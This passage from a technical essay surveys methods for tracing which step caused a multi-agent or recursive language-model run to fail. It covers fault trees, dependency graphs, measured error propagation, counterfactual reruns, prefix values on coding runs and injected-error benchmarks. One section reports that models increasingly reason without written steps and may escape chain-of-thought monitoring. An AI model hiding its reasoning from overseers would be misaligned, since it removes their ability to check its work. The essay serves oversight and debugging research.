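These figures assume that the three attempts at a question go wrong independently. If a fifth of the errors were common to all three, the root error with votes would level off at about 0.015 instead of 0.012. Bad splits do more damage. If 2% of splits were bad, the root error would rise from 0.054 to 0.081 without votes, and from 0.012 to 0.021 with them. Voting can mask a bad split lower in the tree, because each attempt at a subquestion makes its own split, but it can't mask a bad split of the root question, which is split only once.

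The costs of recursive language models are uneven in some of the same ways. Zhang and colleagues report that the median run with GPT-5 was cheaper than giving the model the whole input directly, but the average run was more expensive because the model had difficulty finding an answer in a few runs. On one task, with a depth limit of 2, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. They leave the risk of "exploding sub-call costs" to future work. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated their core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant sub-calls and "token explosions".

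The random tree is probably too simple because it ignores that subquestions should usually be easier than their parents. The chance of a split ought to fall with depth, which would keep the trees smaller. A more basic limitation is that the method only gives averages for a type of task. A developer can use it to choose a depth limit or decide whether votes are worth using, but it has no minimal cut sets, and an overseer can't use it to decide which answer to check in a particular run.

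### Recovering the graph from a finished log

The log of a finished run contains the questions the model actually generated. Two recent systems use language models to turn the log of a failed run into a graph of the dependencies between steps. Both then look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIEF. A language model divides the log into subtasks, using worked examples of similar tasks, and checks the division against the log. It sorts what each agent did into observations, thoughts, actions and results. It then links the subtasks, the agents and the steps, recording which outputs became inputs to later steps.

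For each subtask, the model also writes down what success would have required. CHIEF goes through the subtasks from last to first, looking for ones that didn't meet those requirements, and narrows the search to an agent and then to a step. It then discards errors that came from an earlier step and errors that the agents later corrected.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeFA, a system that uses two kinds of link between steps. Some links come from how the agents communicate, such as the link between a request to a tool and the tool's result. A language model writes rules for recognising these, and an ordinary program applies them. The model finds the other links itself by looking for steps that used earlier content. DeFA then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what later steps did with them, and chooses one step as the decisive error.

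In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left it out and put the next film, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in the top ten. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

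Researchers test such systems on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people have marked the decisive step. Hand-designed systems produced 58 of the runs, and automatically generated systems produced the other 126. The newer Who&When Pro uses deliberately injected errors. The table compares how often the graph-based systems found the exact step with how often a language model found it by reading the whole log. DeFA's ranges cover three language models.

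| Logs | System | Exact step found with the graph | Exact step found by simply reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 hand-designed | CHIEF | 29% | 5% |
| Who&When, 126 generated | CHIEF | 52% | 13% |
| Who&When, all 184 | DeFA | 49–53% | 15–18% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | DeFA | 76–80% | 68–72% |

The graphs clearly help on Who&When. DeFA is much more accurate on Pro, but simple reading also does far better there, so the difference is due more to the collection than to the graph. Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

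Both systems are better at identifying the responsible agent than the exact step. CHIEF identified the right agent in about 77% of logs, and DeFA did so in 69–72% of the Who&When logs. Some of the step errors may come from uncertain labels, since people often disagree about where reasoning first went wrong, as they did with the physics solutions.

CHIEF's figures come from runs in which it received the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy on the generated logs fell from 52% to 46%. CHIEF also takes its worked examples from the two collections that the Who&When tasks came from. It excludes the task under analysis, but a completely new kind of task might have no helpful examples.

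A graph is not enough without a good way to search it. When a language model was given CHIEF's graph for the hand-designed logs but no method for searching it, it found the exact step of the error more often than by simply reading the logs (19% versus 5%), but it identified the right agent less often (38% versus 50%). Wang, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucinated links in the graph can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

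Even a perfect dependency graph would not be a fault tree, because its links don't specify the gates. The analyst still has to find out how each step combined its inputs. The graph also covers only one run, so it omits the questions that a different early answer would have led to.

These systems can detect missing questions. CHIEF's description of what a subtask required comes partly from the original task, so it may include something that no agent looked into. DeFA likewise looks for necessary operations that the agents omitted. It may still be unclear whether the error lies in the question or the answer. In one log, the task specified that a place had to be within a five-minute walk. The agent in charge noted this at step 14, the agent searching the web ignored it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. The error is a bad split if the first agent failed to pass the condition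 on properly, and a wrong subanswer if it did pass it on.

### Combining measured responses

Another approach measures how each agent reacts to errors to predict how an error will spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations.

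They use many such pairs to estimate how changes in earlier agents' outputs affect each agent's input, and how changes in that input affect the agent's output. Each estimate is a table of numbers to multiply the changes by. They predict the effect on the final answer by multiplying the numbers along each path from the planted error to the end, then adding the results. If agents go back and forth for several rounds, each round counts as a new set of steps, so the paths never form a loop.

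Suppose the reservoir calculation has only one kind of error, each route passes on 0.9 of a change in the survey, the vote passes on 0.3 of a change in each route, and the division passes on the whole change. An error in the survey reaches the answer along three paths, so its predicted effect is 3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.81. An error in the data that only route 1 receives has one path and a predicted effect of 0.27.

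Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows, including a chain, a vote and a debate, with three Qwen models. They scored how well it ranked situations by the size of the effect on the final output, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for predicting the final change directly from the planted one, without using the steps in between. This suggests that the structure is informative even when the responses of individual agents are approximate.

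The predicted sizes were less accurate than the ranking. For changes scored from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the direct method's 0.25 to 0.26. The scores measure how much an output changes, not how likely it is to be wrong, so an analyst can't use them as probabilities in a fault tree.

Adding up paths also can't reproduce a vote. If a change in one route alone has no effect on the vote, the method predicts that the same change in all three routes has no effect either, when in fact the vote would fail. In the workflows, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the planted error, but only by about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. The method can't represent one error cancelling another either, because none of the multipliers can be negative.

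The measurements can still be useful for repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled agents in the workflows, then restored only one. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged workflows' 32%, when they restored the agent whose output had deteriorated by more than the earlier agents could account for.

All six workflows were fixed designs, however, and the researchers leave structures that change during a run to future work. They recommend about 100 measurements for each agent's role, but a subquestion that a model has just generated has none. One possible solution is to measure types of step and assume, for example, that a new lookup will behave like earlier lookups. The accuracy of the prediction would then depend on how similar the steps are.

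### Steps that never appear in writing

A log contains only what the model wrote down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

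The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps.

A basic event in a fault tree, such as "the demand figure is wrong", can cover any number of unwritten steps, as long as someone can estimate how often the figure is wrong. Hidden steps are dangerous when several components share them. If a model silently converts the survey's units before it writes out the three routes, the log will contain three separate calculations but not the conversion they all depend on, and the fault tree would omit a single-point failure.

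Using a separate call for each subquestion reduces this risk. One call can affect another only through the text or data passed between them, so an unwritten conversion in one route would not carry over to the next, although the model might make the same mistake again. But a model that can solve longer problems in a single call has less reason to split them. In the random tree, lowering the chance of a split from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the average number of direct answers from 3 to 1.3. An overseer would have fewer answers to check, but each would contain more hidden work.

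## Finding the fatal step by rerunning from the middle

The direct way to find out how a run would have ended if one step had been different is to go back to that step, change it and run the rest again. A log can't show this because it only records what happened in one run.

### Decisive errors

The Who&When collection (2025) came with a definition based on this idea, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Starting from a failed run, you keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the system carry on from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a *decisive error*. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the root cause.

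Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, write this as a formula. For a failed run τ, let R(τ, t) be the run that results from taking the ideal action at step t and simulating everything after it again. Then

K(τ) = {t : R(τ, t) succeeds} and t* = the smallest t in K(τ).

They define t* only when K(τ) has at least one member, so they allow for failures without a decisive step.

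Many researchers apply this definition without rerunning anything. Xia and colleagues' system has a language model read the log and estimate which step fits the definition. People also marked the steps in Who&When by reading logs.

### Which errors are decisive in a fixed tree

Suppose the fault tree is coherent and complete, and the analyst can repair one component without changing anything else in the run. The repair then fixes a failed run only if the component belongs to every minimal cut set whose components have all failed. If one of those sets doesn't contain the repaired component, all of that set's components are still failed after the repair, so the top event still occurs.

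For the reservoir, this gives three kinds of failed run:

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs | Decisive errors |
|---|---|---|
| One of the survey, the demand figure and the voting step, and at most one route | 54% | The single-point failure |
| Exactly two routes, and none of those three | 42% | Both routes |
| Anything more | 4% | None |

The last row, 3.7% before rounding, includes runs in which the survey and the demand figure are both wrong and runs in which all three routes are wrong. To rescue such a run, an overseer has to repair at least one member of every cut set that has fully failed. That means repairing both the survey and the demand figure in the first case, and any two of the routes in the second.

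Failures without a decisive error become common when a system has many unreliable steps. In a chain of twenty steps that must all be right, each wrong 10% of the time, only 31% of failed runs contain exactly one error. The other 69% contain two or more, so they have no decisive error.

The middle row has two decisive errors, and the earliest-error rule picks whichever comes first in the log. If the routes always run in the order 1, 2, 3, it picks route 1 in 28% of failed runs, route 2 in 14% and route 3 in none, even though the three routes are equally unreliable and a mistake on any of them does the same damage. Counting every decisive error instead gives each route 28%, which is the share of failures that would disappear if that route were never wrong.

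*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* criticises existing test collections for assuming that each failure has a single root cause, when there are often several plausible ones. The reservoir example shows that a failure can have several plausible root causes even when everyone agrees on the facts.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that can divide the blame among errors with *Shapley values*. It considers every possible order of repairing the errors one at a time, and each error's share of the blame is the fraction of orders in which its repair rescues the run. With two wrong routes, each gets half. The survey and the demand figure also get half each when both are wrong, and three wrong routes get a third each, although none of these errors is decisive. If the demand figure and route 1 are wrong, the demand figure gets all the blame. The tool's developer has validated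 it only on synthetic examples.

### Why a rerun gives a probability

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning from a changed step may change the later steps too. Suppose the reservoir calculation looks up the survey and the demand figure, works through the three routes in order, and then takes the vote. In one run, routes 1 and 3 are wrong. If an overseer corrects route 1 and the system then redoes routes 2 and 3 and the vote, the answer is right with probability 0.985. If the overseer leaves route 1's mistake in place and reruns only what follows, the answer is still right with probability 0.806, because route 3 will probably not go wrong again.

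A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the correction mattered. Rerunning from the survey, which was right all along, would also produce a right answer 95% of the time. Xia and colleagues' formula doesn't require the original action to have been wrong, so with random continuations the first step of a run could easily count as decisive. This problem doesn't arise for agents that always act the same way in the same situation, because rerunning from a right action reproduces the failure.

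Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with luck by using a placebo. They restore the state before the chosen step and let the agent continue several times from the corrected action. They do the same from the agent's original action and subtract the second success rate from the first. In the reservoir run, this would give:

| Step | Success after a right action | Success after the original action | Difference |
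|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (was right) | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0 |
| Route 1 (was wrong) | 0.985 | 0.806 | 0.179 |
| Route 3 (was wrong) | 0.995 | 0 | 0.995 |

In the fixed tree, the two wrong routes were equally decisive. Here route 3 matters far more, because by the time it goes wrong, the system can no longer avoid a second mistake.

A stored decomposition tree still allows the stricter test. The overseer can correct route 1, keep the recorded results of routes 2 and 3, and redo only the vote and the division. This works only if the corrected answer would have led to the same later questions, because the tree has no recorded answers to different ones.

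Canale and Soulis applied their method to 62 failures in a simulated online retailer, where small models had to handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They chose systematic failures. The agent failed at least two of three attempts at each task, and reruns from its original action succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. Thirteen stronger models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. Replacements from the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, though its lead over the others could be due to chance.

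For five of the failures, no model found a repair. These runs may have had no decisive error, or the models may have missed it. Canale and Soulis also point out that the step where a repair works need not be the step where the trouble began. An agent might misread a policy early on, and a later action that shows it the right policy could still save the run.

Explaining a failure and preventing one turned out to be different skills. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but did worst on this test.

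### Prefix values

The success rates in the last table are examples of *prefix values*. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history hₜ, which is everything up to step t, with the steps it has left. Before the first step, this is just the agent's success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The *value drop* at step t is

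V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

In the reservoir run with two wrong routes, suppose the model also began by getting the date of the dam wrong:

| Step | Prefix value afterwards | Value drop |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.94 | – |
| Date of the dam wrong | 0.94 | 0 |
| Survey right | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Demand figure right | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Route 1 wrong | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Route 2 right | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| Route 3 wrong | 0 | 0.90 |

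The drops add up to 0.94, the value at the start. Negative drops are gains, because each right step removes one way to fail.

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. In this run, that is route 3. Under the rule from Who&When, it would be route 1. Both errors were necessary for the failure, but the system was still likely to succeed after the first.

The *point of no return* is the earliest step after which the agent has almost no chance of succeeding. In the reservoir run, this is also route 3. In a fault tree without repairs, the chance of success reaches zero when the errors so far include a complete minimal cut set.

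The kinds of error from earlier sections leave different traces in the values:

- An inconsequential error causes no drop.
- A recoverable error causes a partial drop, because some continuations repair it. With the checker that repairs 70% of wrong demand figures, the value after such an error would be 0.7 × 0.967 = 0.68.
- A fatal error takes the value to zero, or completes a set of errors that does.

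A masked error also causes a partial drop, as in route 1. No one can tell it from a recoverable error by the values alone, so someone has to check whether the agent corrected the mistake or outvoted it in the successful continuations.

A small drop doesn't always mean an error was harmless, either. The drop compares a step with what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose a model takes the demand figure from the wrong table in 95% of runs, and the mistake is fatal every time. Its chance of success is then at most 5% before it looks up the figure, so the mistake can't lower it by more than 5 percentage points. Prefix values show where one agent lost a task it could have completed, but they are much less informative about mistakes the agent nearly always makes.

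### Forty-seven failed coding runs

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for an agent that repairs faults in real software. They used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported software problems with tests that determine whether a repair works. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B and had at most 100 steps per run. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs.

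Most tasks were unsuitable because the agent solved 77 of them in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Shen and colleagues chose failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, where a failed run had started with a real chance of success. They also discarded runs they couldn't reproduce exactly, which left 47 runs.

They estimated the values for each run as follows:

1. They executed the recorded commands again and saved the state every few steps.
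2. From each saved state, the agent continued eight times.
3. Where the success rate fell by at least a quarter between two saved states, they tested steps in between to narrow down the fall.
4. They ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.
5. They looked for the earliest state where 24 continuations all failed, which puts the chance of success below about 10% with 95% confidence.

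This took 331 continuations per run on average, or 15,576 in total. About 55 of the 331 served only to test labels from language models.

Those labels came from four OpenAI models that read each failed run and marked its earliest mistake. The models marked a step 162 times and found no mistake 26 times.

| Position of the marked step | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step | 7 |
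| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

Shen and colleagues then measured the value directly before and after 95 of the marked steps. The success rate did not fall at 64 of them (67%), fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by more at only four.

One agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in a plotting library. When it was rerun from the end of step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6 it searched for a different part of the code because it thought the fault was there, and all 32 continuations from after that step failed. The search was harmless, but the agent had adopted a wrong explanation. Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent first wrote the explanation out in full, and the other marked a test at step 49.

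This was typical. The decisive step came 28% of the way through the median run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. In four-fifths of the decisive steps, the agent only read something. Someone who checks an agent's changes but not what it concluded from its reading would therefore often look too late.

The figure of 7 out of 162 makes the judges look worse than the evidence warrants, because the decisive step is itself uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, Shen and colleagues' own method found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The success rate fell gradually over many steps, and any of several small drops could have been the largest.

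The 67% figure is more direct but also has limits. Shen and colleagues used at least 16 continuations on each side of a marked step. If the true success rate fell from 50% to 40%, a sample that small would show no drop about a third of the time. And a step taken when the chance of success is already near zero can't lower it much, however bad the step is. The 64 steps without a drop therefore include some real mistakes that came too late to matter.

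A software engineer did somewhat better on this measure, though on very few labels. The engineer looked for the first mistake in 30 of the failed runs. Shen and colleagues probed ten of the steps the engineer marked, and the success rate did not fall at five of them. The engineer also found a mistake in only one of ten successful runs, whereas the two newest OpenAI models each found mistakes in eight of the ten.

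### What restarting gains

Knowing where a run was lost is useful if the agent can start the task again. Restarting gives up the steps already used, so Shen and colleagues restart a run only when a fresh attempt with the remaining steps would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing.

Shen and colleagues calculate that this would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Waiting until the point of no return would give 53%. Restarting wherever a judge marked a mistake would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 points, depending on the judge. This comparison favours the measured values, because it assumes that a policy based on them would never restart a run that was going to succeed, while the judges' policies do restart such runs and lose some successes as a result.

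Real restarts supported part of the calculation. For each of the 30 runs with a suitable restart point, the agent made eight new attempts, limited to the steps it would have had left. It succeeded in 39% of these attempts, compared with a predicted 45%. The estimated success rate for continuing was 26%.

The gain doesn't include the compute needed to find the restart point. A developer who could run hundreds of continuations, and had tests to recognise a good result, could keep a continuation that passed. For now, the method is better suited to evaluating less compute-intensive warning signs than to running alongside an agent.

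Shen and colleagues repeated the study with 60 failed runs from Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model. The success rate did not fall at 63% of the marked steps they probed, close to the first result. Restarting gained only 5 points, because a weak agent's fresh attempt is less likely to succeed. Running out of steps also affected these results much more. The agent used up its remaining steps in more than half of the continuations, so part of the fall in value came from lost time rather than mistakes.

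Shen and colleagues studied tasks that the agent sometimes completed, while Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. Prefix values suit failures on tasks the agent can sometimes complete. For repeated failures, replacing an action is more suitable because it can introduce a better action than the agent would have chosen.

### Labels made by injecting errors

Researchers can introduce a decisive error themselves instead of searching for one. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error at one step and lets the agents continue. It contains 12,326 failed runs produced this way.

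Injecting the error gives each failure a known starting point, but a collection of only failed runs excludes harmless errors. In the reservoir example, a wrong demand figure would always enter the collection, while a wrong date for the dam never would. If someone injected a mistake on route 1, the run would fail only 19% of the time, and each of those failures would also contain a second mistake that nobody had injected. The label would be route 1, although the other mistake was just as necessary for the failure. If someone injected errors into the demand figure and route 1 equally often, 84% of the failures would come from the demand figure.

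The failed runs therefore can't show how often an error is fatal. To show that, the developers would also have to publish how many injected errors made no difference at each kind of step. That would come close to measuring each step's importance.

Injected errors can also be too easy to find. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time, so it can't detect when a step contradicts an earlier one. On 311 *Who&When Pro* runs from an agent that plays text-based games, it still found every injected error, while GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found 59%. On 3,276 runs from another agent, the classifier found 95%.

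In the game runs, the steps generated after the injected error contained no written reasoning, so the agent's reasoning almost always stopped at the error. Models trained on these runs learned to rely on this pattern and found at least 99.7% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 4 points.

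Natural failures don't have these traces. Another collection, AFTraj, contains both injected and natural errors. A similar classifier found 66% of the injected errors in it and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The high scores of DeFA, the graph-based system, on *Who&When Pro* may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would diagnose ordinary failures.

### Restored states that behave differently

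Rerunning from the middle also requires the restored state to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this requirement in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so a language model's randomness could not affect the result.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states, restored each one five times and let the program continue. The five copies behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the original run's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they matched one another. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp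 saved the position too, every copy matched the original.

The missing position was a common cause, so comparing the copies could not reveal it. Only a comparison with the original run could.

The differences never changed the final grade, because the program retried each failed tool until it worked. A language model might instead change its plan when a tool fails. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether that happens, and they report that none of the earlier replay methods they examined came with a measurement of how faithfully it restores a run.

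How faithful a replay must be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a correction would have saved a particular run needs everything else to happen exactly as before. This may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched.

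A prefix's value can be estimated from continuations that individually differ from the original, as long as success is as likely as it would have been from the original state. Shen and colleagues compared the output of every command with the recorded output and rejected a run at the first mismatch, which excluded about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay. For five runs, they also found that continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as the agent's ordinary attempts.

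### Whether the model could have avoided the error

Written reasoning is much easier to restart from the middle because there are no files or tools to restore. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* used Gemini 3 Pro to mark each paragraph of a small model's solutions as valid or invalid, with people checking the quality. The paper calls the change from a valid paragraph to an invalid one a *failure onset*. The small model then continued several times from the last valid paragraph, and in more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer.

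The researchers call these failures locally recoverable, but their restart removes the error before the model continues, so it tests whether the model could have avoided the error, not whether it could have repaired it. To measure the value drop, they would also have needed to run the model from just after the invalid paragraph.

The 20% depends on the number of attempts, so it is not a prefix value either. If the model succeeds from a given paragraph 5% of the time, ten continuations have a 40% chance of including at least one success. In most of the failed solutions, no continuation succeeded even without the invalid paragraph, so the model's chance of success was probably already low before the mistake that Gemini marked, as it was at many of the steps marked by Shen and colleagues' judges.

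Over 85% of the failure onsets came in the first 30% of the solution. The decisive steps in the coding runs also came early, as did the errors that Wang and colleagues traced in their 95 failed runs, although the three studies located errors in different ways.

The small model was also unusually uncertain about its next word at these onsets. Detecting a sudden rise in uncertainty takes almost no computation, so it could help to decide where to run continuations. Judges' labels were little help with that decision. When Shen and colleagues simulated a search that tried GPT-6.1 Sol's marked step first, the label led to a confirmed large drop in only 40 of 940 attempts, and the average number of continuations fell only from 276 to 255.
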